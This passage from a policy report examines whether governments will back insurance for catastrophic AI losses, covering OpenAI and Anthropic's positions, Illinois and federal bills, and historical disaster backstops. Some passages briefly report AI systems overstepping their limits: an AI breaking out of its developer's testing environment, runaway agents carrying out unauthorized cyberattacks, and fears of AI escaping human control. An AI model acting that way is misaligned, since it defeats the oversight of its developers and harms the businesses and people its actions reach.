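The argument is persuasive for ordinary claims, which make up most AI losses so far. It is weaker for a fault that harms thousands of customers at once, because better cover for separate accidents does not make correlated losses easier to bear. It also relies partly on the silent cover that insurers are now removing; Abraham and Sharkey circulated a draft in November 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect.

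Their example of cyber insurance is also less encouraging than it sounds. FDD puts cyber premiums at a little over $14 billion worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of $16.6 billion for the United States alone. American premiums fell by 7 percent in 2024. FDD considers the market immature after two decades and expects insurers to need decades more to build a good claims record.

CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that AI is spreading much faster. Cyber insurers never developed a reliable way to check customers' claims about their security, and AI insurers need one even more. CSIS cites the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, which assessed generative AI in October 2025 against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Only one criterion raised no concern, and generative AI failed three: the largest possible loss is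 too great, the average loss is too hard to estimate, and customers know far more about their own systems than insurers do.

Demand for AI cover exists. In the association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for policies that expressly covered generative AI. The respondents were not committing to buy, and American restaurants that had just lived through a pandemic were still reluctant to pay for pandemic cover. But the survey gives insurers a reason to keep developing products, which supports Abraham and Sharkey's argument.

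CSIS may well be right that the private market will develop too slowly, but that does not mean Congress will step in. Cyber insurance left most losses uncovered for 20 years, and legislators tolerated this because enough companies could buy some cover and the rest carried on without it. AI insurance could stay that way for a long time, with policies that prevent a crisis in the market but are too small to pay for a catastrophe.

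Large companies can also set up subsidiaries, called captives, to insure their own risks. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, received $270 million from its insurers when the pandemic forced it to cancel its 2020 championships, and in 2022 it formed a captive for event cancellation and liability. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives too. But a captive doesn't help a small company that builds its product on someone else's model. If the largest companies use captives, the small ones may have to campaign for a backstop without them.

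## Who has asked for an AI backstop, and how governments have answered

As of early December 2026, no AI developer, insurers' trade association or coalition of deployers appears to have publicly asked a government for a standing promise to pay for catastrophic AI losses. OpenAI has asked for help financing AI infrastructure, and it supported a state bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits. The Trump administration has ruled out both a bailout and a liability shield, in language that also makes a backstop harder to propose.

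Organized businesses campaigned for both TRIA and the Price-Anderson Act. If an AI backstop needs a similar campaign, it has not started.

### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centers. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", Friar replied, "Exactly." Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, later quoted the exchange in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

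Friar was talking about a loan guarantee, under which the government repays the lender if the borrower cannot, so the lender charges less interest. It would cost taxpayers money if customers bought less AI than OpenAI expected, even if OpenAI's models had never harmed anyone. If a model did cause a disaster, the guarantee would protect the banks that had financed the chips but would not compensate the victims.

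In March 2025 OpenAI recommended that the government offer tax credits and loans to companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also suggested grants and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment.

Soon after her remark, Friar said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". On November 6, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted that there would be "no federal bailout of AI". A day later, officials speaking anonymously said a financial backstop for AI companies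 was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

None of these statements dealt with compensation for people an AI system had injured. When the government refused an "AI backstop," no one had yet asked it for one that would pay for accidents.

### Altman on insurance

Altman had discussed insurance for harm a few weeks earlier, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen at a conference on October 17. Cowen said that the federal government insures nuclear plants because people worry about them even when they are safe, and asked whether AI companies would end up in the same position. (For large reactors, that federal cover ended in 1982.)

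In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that when something becomes big enough, the federal government is in effect its insurer of last resort, "whether or not they are on paper", and gave past financial crises as examples. He expected AI to become that big, but he did not expect the government to write insurance policies for it as it might for nuclear plants. He later added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

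The interview came out on the same day as Friar's remark, and coverage treated the two as one story. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout* quoted them side by side and said an average listener might hear several OpenAI executives asking for a guarantee against failure. But Altman had made a prediction, and he had said he did not want the most obvious version of it to come true.

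The prediction still matters for a backstop because a company that expects the government to step in after a catastrophe anyway has little reason to pay premiums for a written promise. Altman did not propose paying for the protection he expected, but Trout, who starts from the same expectation, argues that the government should therefore charge developers beforehand.

### Senator Warren's questions

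Warren was the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles banking and insurance. In a November 18 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whether officials had met AI companies about a federal backstop and whether they had prepared plans for an "explicit or implicit" one. The letter defined a backstop as loan guarantees, tax credits or similar subsidies.

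Warren asked Sacks for answers by December 1, but he had not replied when she wrote to Altman on January 28, 2026. By then OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Warren calculated that this could exceed its revenue by as much as $300 billion, even if the company met its own optimistic sales forecasts. She also pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but had not rejected loans and guarantees for the whole industry, which would also benefit OpenAI.

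Her letters make a backstop for AI accidents harder to win support for, because anyone who proposes one will first have to explain that it isn't the bailout Warren warned about. But she called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for critical industries, provided that taxpayers did not carry the risk while investors took the rewards. She also asked how the public would share in the benefits of any backstop. Supporters of a scheme that charged developers a premium, or recovered its costs from them afterwards, could at least answer that question.

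### The Illinois liability shield

The clearest case of a developer seeking protection from claims for harm is OpenAI's support in early 2026 for an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill applied to disasters in which an advanced model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the protection extended to cases in which a model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

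This is a liability shield, because the bill offered the victims no other source of money. Its threshold also means that a developer could owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer causes $900 million of property damage and injures nobody. The shield does not apply, so the victims can sue for the full amount under ordinary law. If the damage is $1.1 billion, the shield applies and the developer owes nothing. Under a backstop, the developer or its insurer would still pay the retention.

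OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Two law professors disagreed. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that companies are typically liable for highly dangerous activities even when they are not at fault, so a test of intent or recklessness set a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

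Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for AI developers. Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

OpenAI later reversed its position on SB 3444. Illinois enacted a law with a different approach, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pay an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law each year. The state attorney general can seek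 penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The summary by Levi and colleagues mentions no liability shield, compensation fund or duty to buy insurance. The penalties would be tiny compared with a $1 billion disaster, so victims would still depend on ordinary lawsuits. But the law could help private insurers indirectly, because it requires developers to publish redacted audit reports, and insurers have had little independent information about how these companies manage their risks.

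### The Treasury secretary refuses

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on September 21, 2026, that AI labs had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking for a liability shield. "That's good business for them, bad business for the American people," he said, as quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Earlier that month, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 percent.

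It is not clear which request Bessent meant. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking the labs to slow down and suggesting that governments would need to help make safety standards binding. Altman had also called for guardrails. As Pringle describes them, both were requests for regulation. OpenAI did request a liability shield when it supported SB 3444, but that was five months earlier and in a different capital.

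Bessent's wording went beyond lawsuits. He said the administration could not tell the companies that "we absolve you of responsibility, and the government's going to take responsibility". A federal indemnity like the one in the 1957 nuclear law would do something close to that. His objection applies less clearly to federal reinsurance along the lines of TRIA, because the developer would remain liable, its insurer would pay the claim, and the government would share the insurer's cost. Nobody seems to have asked Bessent about reinsurance, though the question would fall to his department, which runs the terrorism program.

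### A warning in October, an incentive in November

Bessent and Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new AI rules. The administration began to act on that preference in October, after Anthropic disclosed a security breach. On October 9 the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It did not specify a penalty.

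Legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable when an AI agent does harm. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide blame between the developer and the company that gave the agent its instructions. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said both questions were unsettled.

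This uncertainty about liability also weakens demand for a backstop. General Electric wanted an indemnity in the 1950s because its managers could easily imagine the claims that would follow a reactor accident. An AI developer that doubts a court would hold it responsible has less to insure against. A few large verdicts could change that quickly, much as lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led manufacturers to seek protection from Congress in the 1980s.

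At a White House meeting on November 12, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They thought the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from reporting what had gone wrong. Eastland (2026) reported this in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, citing an administration official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private, and called the advice a turnaround from the October warning.

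The change applies only to regulatory liability, which means fines and other action by government agencies. A company whose systems an AI agent had broken into could still sue the developer, and the change provides no public money. The administration offered some legal relief in exchange for information. A backstop law could include a similar exchange, with developers reporting incidents as a condition of cover, although the officials do not appear to have discussed one.

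### What the bills in Congress contain

The most developed bipartisan proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models and set national rules on safety plans, incident reports and audits. A few members of both parties supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

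The draft would have left lawsuits largely unaffected. It preserved claims, including those for defective products, under the common law, the rules that judges have built up through past cases. The official summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), mentions no federal payment for losses, cap on damages or duty to carry insurance. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, warned companies that use AI not to assume that the draft would free them from the complexity of state law, including on product liability and breach of contract.

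Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues later introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, a sponsor, noted that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The announcement from Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, describes audits, incident reports and risk assessments but again does not mention a backstop.

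Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Developers would also have to test their models and let independent evaluators review them. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes no cap, insurance requirement or public compensation. The bill was meant to prevent a catastrophe but apparently included no way to pay for one, although Anthropic would soon tell investors that a catastrophe could exceed its insurance.

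Most of the other federal proposals would make it easier to hold AI companies responsible. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs or inadequate warnings, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft bill that would repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), Barnes & Thornburg expects the repeal to change AI companies' legal exposure significantly.

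In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse, Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to stop attacks by runaway agents.

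| Proposal | Main purpose | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | National safety rules | Keeps common-law claims |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | None described in the announcement |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, and power to block models | None reported |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal product liability | Creates new claims |
| Blackburn's draft | National AI rules | Repeals Section 230 |
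| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, and power to block models | Sets a standard of care |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for harm by AI agents | Makes third-party claims easier |

The CLAIM Act, a draft that Trahan released on October 7, may matter most for insurance. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents do harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers' contracts cap what they owe customers, but those caps don't apply to third parties, who never signed the contracts. If a hospital's AI agent shut down a neighboring business's computers, the hospital might recover only a year's fees from the developer, while the business could seek its full loss.

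A law like that would increase the claims a developer might have to pay after a large failure, which would make insurance more valuable. Its supporters want to make developers more careful, but they could also unintentionally give developers their first strong reason to ask for a backstop.

### Insurers and the companies that use AI

Insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, which is a cheaper way to deal with the risk than lobbying Congress. Their trade associations wanted public money for pandemic losses but not for hurricane and wildfire losses, and they have not said publicly whether they want it for AI losses.

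Brokers have more reason to worry, because they earn commissions by finding cover for clients. In July 2025 Kevin Kalinich of Aon told a Senate subcommittee that insurers' standards act as guardrails by setting the level of risk that businesses consider acceptable. CSIS quotes the testimony to support its view that insurance already regulates how American companies use AI. In the quoted passage, Kalinich argues for private insurance and does not ask for federal money.

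Deployers would have the best claim to sympathy, since many are ordinary businesses that did not build the model and cannot inspect it. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. If buyers start to demand proof of AI cover, a software company could lose contracts when its insurer excludes AI losses. Deployers would then have a concrete complaint like the one property owners took to Congress in 2002.

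For now most of them have little to complain about, though CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions are normal. Lawsuits may draw attention to the problem sooner. CSIS cites figures from Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits about generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The count started from almost nothing, and Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits, so the figure is better evidence that lawsuits are increasing than of how much money is at stake.

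The most explicit request for an American backstop therefore comes from a think tank, CSIS. It also recommends a federal database of AI incidents and licensed private organizations to verify companies' safety practices. These recommendations have made more progress, since the Obernolte-Trahan draft already had versions of both, with mandatory incident reports and licensed verifiers. Legislators have not yet shown interest in sharing insurers' losses, though they have in the information insurers need.

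### What the midterms changed

Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, plan bills on data centers' electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and developers' liability, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Trahan will pursue both testing and liability. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. None of the plans Reuters describes includes a backstop.

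There was still no sign of one a month later. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press story that Broadband Breakfast ran on December 4, opened by emphasizing unauthorized cyberattacks by advanced models and the fear that AI could escape human control.

Trump can veto any of these bills, and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He also thought Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. The TRIA renewal would be a natural place for an insurance measure.

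Mills was talking about regulation, and a disaster could produce regulation without producing a backstop. In Kingdon's account, a policy window closes if no proposal is ready. If an AI disaster happened in 2027, Congress would have draft laws on testing, blocking models and suing developers, but apparently no draft law to share insured losses. Someone could write one in a few weeks by adapting TRIA, but the liability bills would already have sponsors and committees that had held hearings on them.

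The election also made an early deal with industry less likely. Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles terrorism insurance, and she has spent a year warning against giving AI companies public support on easy terms. A proposal would have to get past her and then past a Treasury secretary who has said the labs must take responsibility for themselves. Because their reasons are similar, a change of party at the White House might not improve its chances.

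### China, Europe and Britain

Chinese ministries issued guidelines in March 2026, without waiting for a campaign, that treat insurance as part of technology policy, alongside other ways of getting new products into use. CSIS describes measures meant to make AI insurance cheaper, more effective and easier for businesses to buy, and says the aim is to speed up adoption.

But the national risk reserves that the guidelines call for are not a backstop, because a reserve can pay out only the money set aside in ordinary years. If a reserve held $2 billion and an AI failure cost insurers $50 billion, the guidelines would not settle who pays the remaining $48 billion.

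The difference may be smaller in practice. CSIS refers to a Chinese "state-carrier model", in which state-owned insurers carry much of the risk. A government that owns the insurers can keep them solvent after a disaster without having promised to do so. Altman expects a similar rescue from the US government, except that Chinese officials would control the companies they were saving. China's policy is also weak evidence for the forecast that industry can obtain a backstop early, because Chinese officials acted for their own reasons.

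In Europe the debate has been about who should pay compensation. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability law in 2025. A separate product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. Britain passed a law in 2018 under which the insurer of a self-driving car pays accident victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The directive and the British law help victims collect from private companies but provide no public money for losses those companies cannot bear. No British or European plan for an AI equivalent of Pool Re seems to have reached a legislature.

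### Would developers rather have a shield?

A common explanation for the lack of a campaign by developers is that they prefer a free liability shield to a backstop with premiums and conditions. They have a financial reason to. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets and faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of harm. Because it can't lose more than it owns, its expected loss without protection is $200 million a year. If a backstop made the developer pay the first $5 billion and covered the rest, the government's expected cost would be 1 percent of $45 billion, or $450 million a year. The government might not charge the developer for this, but if it charged the full amount, the premium alone would exceed the developer's expected loss without protection.

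| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Full liability shield | $0 |
| Backstop with no fee | $50 million |
| No protection | $200 million |
| Backstop with a fee that covers the government's cost | $500 million |

This developer would prefer a shield and would accept a free backstop, but it would rather go unprotected than pay the full fee. But a richer developer that could pay the whole $50 billion would have an expected loss of $500 million without protection, the same as with the backstop and its fee. Its managers might well prefer a steady charge to a small chance of losing $50 billion. So the companies with the most to lose would be the most likely to agree to pay premiums, and a voluntary scheme might never attract the weaker companies whose victims needed it most.

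The public record fits this explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI supported a shield that would have required it to do little more than publish a safety plan, and its chief executive has said he does not want the government writing its policies. But OpenAI then reversed its position, and it was only one company. Anthropic opposed the same shield, although it could have had the legal protection without giving anything up, and its own federal proposal does not appear to contain one. Anthropic could still gain from that position, since many of its customers care about safety and a shield would also protect less careful competitors.

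Illinois could hardly have promised to pay for a $50 billion disaster, because a state has to balance its budget and cannot borrow as easily as the federal government. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it preferred a shield to ordinary liability, but not whether it would have preferred a shield to a federal backstop, which nobody was offering.

AI developers might still accept a deal like the one the nuclear industry got in 1957, which combined a low fee, a backstop and a cap on liability in one law. If Congress passes a law like the CLAIM Act first, developers will have more reason to ask for such a deal.

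## Which conditions separate enacted backstops from failed ones

A list of backstops enacted after earlier disasters can't show how often disasters lead to backstops, because it leaves out the disasters that led to none. People who expect a public backstop for AI losses often cite such lists. Suppose 40 disasters shocked insurers over a century and legislatures enacted a backstop after six of them. Only 15 percent of the disasters would have led to a backstop, but the list would leave out the other 34.

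CSIS makes the mistake of citing only enacted backstops in its case for an AI backstop. It compares a failure in a widely used model to terrorism, nuclear accidents and pandemics, and argues that in each category insurers sold cover only after a government agreed to bear the most extreme losses. Its examples are Pool Re and TRIA for terrorism and Price-Anderson for nuclear accidents. It gives no example for pandemics, and Congress never passed a pandemic backstop.

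Other missing disasters include Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Congress created no program after either event. Hugo caused about $4 billion of insured damage, more than any earlier tropical storm. Insurers studied the loss, concluded that no future hurricane would cost them more than $8 billion, and continued as before, according to Torregrosa's *Federal Reinsurance for Disasters* (2002). The bombing cost insurers about $725 million.

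A better test compares failures like these with the programs that passed, including several that the usual list omits.

### Riot and flood insurance, 1968

In the summer of 1967, riots in Detroit, Newark and other American cities cost insurers less than $75 million, compared with $715 million for Hurricane Betsy two years earlier. *Meeting the Insurance Crisis of Our Cities*, the January 1968 report of the President's National Advisory Panel on Insurance in Riot-Affected Areas, gives the fullest account of what insurers wanted. The panel had no doubt that insurers could pay for worse riots, but executives told it they could not keep selling property insurance in inner cities unless government protected them against a catastrophic riot. One of the world's largest reinsurers planned to keep covering riots, but at higher prices and on stricter terms.

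Insurance had been scarce in these neighborhoods before the riots. The panel surveyed about 1,500 business owners in poor areas of six cities, and over 40 percent had serious trouble with property insurance. The problem was severe even in St. Louis, which had no riots. The insurers' warning still mattered to President Johnson because he wanted to rebuild the inner cities and banks would not lend on uninsured buildings.

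Three of the panel's seven members ran insurance companies. The panel proposed offering federal riot reinsurance only to insurers that joined state plans for inner-city property. Those plans required insurers to inspect each building and cover it if the owner kept it in good condition. According to the Congressional Record, a supporter told the Senate that the sponsors had worked out the program with insurers, state regulators and federal officials. The program became law in August 1968, about a year after the riots.

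By 1980 the insurers wanted the program to end. They said private reinsurance was available again, and they were losing money on the state plans (Lübken, *Governing Floods and Riots*, 2010).

The same 1968 law created a national flood insurance program, which had taken much longer to enact. Private insurers had stopped selling flood cover after the Mississippi River flood of 1927 and further losses in 1928. The National Research Council's *Affordability of National Flood Insurance Program Premiums* (2015) traces the 40 years that followed. President Truman asked Congress in 1951 for a program based on private insurance with government reinsurance, but Congress did not act. President Eisenhower tried again after the hurricanes of 1955. Congress passed a flood insurance law in 1956 but found the detailed plans impractical and refused to fund them. The agency set up under the law closed on July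 1, 1957.

Congress had been voting money for flood victims instead. After Hurricane Betsy it passed another relief law, which Johnson called the sixth in 18 months to expand federal aid for disaster victims. That law also ordered a study of insurance, which led to the 1968 program. Under that program, private insurers would share in ordinary losses, and the Treasury would reinsure them in catastrophic years. Residents could buy the insurance only if their town agreed to limit new building on flood-prone land.

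Relief weakened the case for a pandemic backstop in 2020, but it eventually strengthened the case for a flood backstop, because Congress was paying so often that officials wanted property owners to contribute in advance. Although the government was insuring buildings on floodplains, it hoped fewer people would build there.

### Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake

Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about twice as much as they had thought any hurricane could. About ten went bankrupt. Florida had a fund to pay the customers of failed insurers, but it was about $500 million short, according to a Florida Senate staff report. It had $50 million in cash and could collect only $63 million more from other insurers. Thousands of people were living in damaged houses while they waited to be paid. The legislature met in December and authorized bonds to cover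 the gap.

The surviving insurers then tried to leave. Torregrosa reports that 39 companies sought to drop 844,433 Florida homeowners' policies. In May 1993 the legislature barred insurers from canceling home policies to avoid hurricane risk, at first for 180 days, according to the Florida Senate. The ban kept homeowners insured but left insurers with hurricane risk they did not want.

State Farm and Allstate, two of the state's largest insurers, argued that hurricanes were uninsurable. Insurers and legislators went to Washington to ask for a national catastrophe fund but were ignored, according to PropertyCasualty360's *A National Cat Fund* (2007). GAO warned Congress that one of the bills would let insurers keep the safest customers and leave the government with most of the losses but only part of the premiums.

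Florida acted alone in November 1993, when its legislature created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund during a seven-day special session, according to American Banker's *Florida Creates Hurricane Claims Fund That Could Secure Debt*. Home insurers must buy reinsurance from the fund, which pays up to 90 percent of an insurer's hurricane losses above its retention. If the fund runs short, it borrows and repays the debt by charging most property and casualty policies in the state. Florida has no legal duty to add tax money, though Torregrosa thought it might have little choice after a very large storm.

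The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994 and cost insurers nearly as much as Hurricane Andrew. California required every company that sold home insurance to offer earthquake cover as well, so an insurer could avoid earthquake risk only by no longer selling home insurance. Companies with 95 percent of the market stopped or severely restricted their sales.

The legislature responded by setting up the California Earthquake Authority. An insurer could meet its legal duty by offering the authority's policy, which had a 15 percent deductible and paid no more than $5,000 for a home's contents. The state promised no money of its own, so if claims exceeded the authority's resources, each homeowner would receive only a share of what they were owed. The authority got home insurance back on sale, but by 2002 only about 16 percent of California homeowners had earthquake cover, down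 from 30 percent just after the earthquake.

Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake are unusually useful cases because both led to state backstops but no federal one. Florida and California had to keep their housing markets working, while Congress could leave the problem to the states and had already spent $4.4 billion on relief after the 1992 hurricanes and $9.5 billion after the earthquake.

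Businesses needed less government help than homeowners. California did not regulate the price of commercial earthquake insurance, so insurers could charge more and choose which buildings to cover. That market worked well without a state program. Florida's fund covered commercial buildings at first but stopped, partly because private reinsurance for them was widely available. AI losses would fall mainly on businesses, so private cover might return after an AI disaster without government help. But governments did step in to support terrorism insurance, which is also mostly commercial.

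### An oil spill fund that could not spend

Congress created a federal fund for oil spills in 1986 but did not authorize anyone to spend its money or collect revenue for it, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*. Both required a broader law on oil spills, which Congress had still not passed when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989.

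That spill, and three others within one 24-hour period, ended the delay. Both chambers passed the Oil Pollution Act unanimously in August 1990. The act opened the fund and greatly increased what companies could owe for a spill, according to Moorman and Stone's *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*. A five-cent charge on each barrel of oil supplied most of the fund's money, according to EPA's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*.

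The public blamed Exxon, and Congress made companies like Exxon pay more. Congress could approve a compensation fund in the same law because oil companies and their customers would finance it. The half-finished program of 1986 also survived until a disaster gave Congress a reason to complete it, unlike the flood program of 1956.

### Terrorism pools abroad

Reinsurers sell cover around the world, so the September 11 attacks also left businesses in other countries without terrorism insurance. France had required property insurers to cover terrorism since 1986, so they could not exclude it when their reinsurers pulled out. The insurers formed a pool called GAREAT, which began operating in January 2002 with an unlimited state guarantee for the largest losses.

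German insurers founded a specialist company, Extremus, later that year. The insurers and their reinsurers covered the first €3 billion of losses, and the federal government guaranteed another €10 billion. In 2003 Australia overrode terrorism exclusions in commercial property policies and created a public reinsurer with a guarantee of A$10 billion.

The attacks had not damaged property in any of these countries, whose governments were responding to a loss of cover that began in New York. Canada and Japan created no comparable programs, although their insurers relied on many of the same reinsurers, so losing reinsurance was not enough to make a government create one. An AI failure in the United States could likewise cause a loss of cover in other countries, and one of them might pass a backstop before Congress does.

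### The cases compared

The table below compares 12 enacted programs with seven disasters or proposals that led to none. Losses count as bounded if planners could name a plausible maximum for one event. The list of enacted programs is generous because it includes the swine flu law, which covered only one vaccination campaign, and the California authority, which has no promise of public money.

| Case | Sudden loss of cover | Activity stops without it | Organized coalition | Blamed | Losses bounded | Government wants the activity | Result |
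|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1957 | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody yet | No | Yes | Enacted |
| Riots, 1968 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rioters | Partly | Yes | Enacted |
| Floods, 1968 | No | No | Partly | Nature | Yes | No | Enacted |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody yet | No | Yes | Enacted |
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Companies | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
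| Space launch, 1988 | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody yet | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
| Oil spills, 1986–90 | No | No | Unclear | Companies | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
| Pool Re, 1993 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Attackers | No | Yes | Enacted |
| Florida hurricanes, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nature | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
| California earthquakes, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nature | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
| TRIA, 2002 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Attackers | No | Yes | Enacted |
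| Terrorism pools abroad, 2002–03 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Attackers | No | Yes | Enacted |
| Flood plans, 1951–57 | No | No | Unclear | Nature | Yes | No | None |
| World Trade Center bomb, 1993 | No | No | No | Attackers | No | Yes | None |
| Federal disaster reinsurance, 1990s | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nature | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cyberattacks, 2000s to 2026 | No | No | Partly | Attackers | No | Yes | None |
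| Federal home reinsurance, 2007–26 | No | Partly | Split | Nature | Yes | Yes | None |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | No | No | No | Company | Yes | Partly | None |
| Pandemic, 2020 | No | No | Split | Nature | No | No | None |

The presence of an organized coalition best separates enacted backstops from failed ones. Ten of the 12 enacted programs clearly had one, compared with one of the seven failures. But a coalition that wins tends to look well organized afterwards, and companies are more willing to campaign when they think they can succeed. An organized coalition may therefore be partly a sign that a proposal was already likely to pass, rather than the reason it passed.

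The risk that an activity would stop separates enacted programs from failed ones almost as well and is easier to check. It was present, at least in part, in ten of the enacted programs and two of the failures. When builders cannot borrow or companies will not release a vaccine, officials face a problem that relief for past losses does not solve.

A sudden loss of cover often creates that problem, but nuclear and rocket companies faced it because they had never had as much cover as they wanted. The government wanted the activity to continue in 11 of the 12 enacted cases, but also in four of the failed ones, so its support for the activity is not enough on its own to get a backstop enacted.

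Bounded losses made almost no difference to whether a program was enacted, since they were present in half of the enacted programs and four of the seven failures. Congress can cap what the government owes even if nobody knows how bad the damage could be, as it did for nuclear accidents in 1957.

Blame seems to have more effect on who pays for a program than on whether it passes. The public was angry at companies over childhood vaccines, the *Exxon Valdez* and Deepwater Horizon. Congress created or opened a fund in the first two cases, and a tax on the industry's product pays for each fund. It did not do so after Deepwater Horizon, when BP could pay and a fund already existed.

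The main exception is federal disaster reinsurance in the 1990s, which met nearly every condition in the table and still failed. Congress had alternatives, including relief and the state programs, so the lack of an easier alternative may matter as much as any condition in the table. This explanation is tentative, however, because it was devised after seeing which case did not fit.

### How little 19 cases can prove

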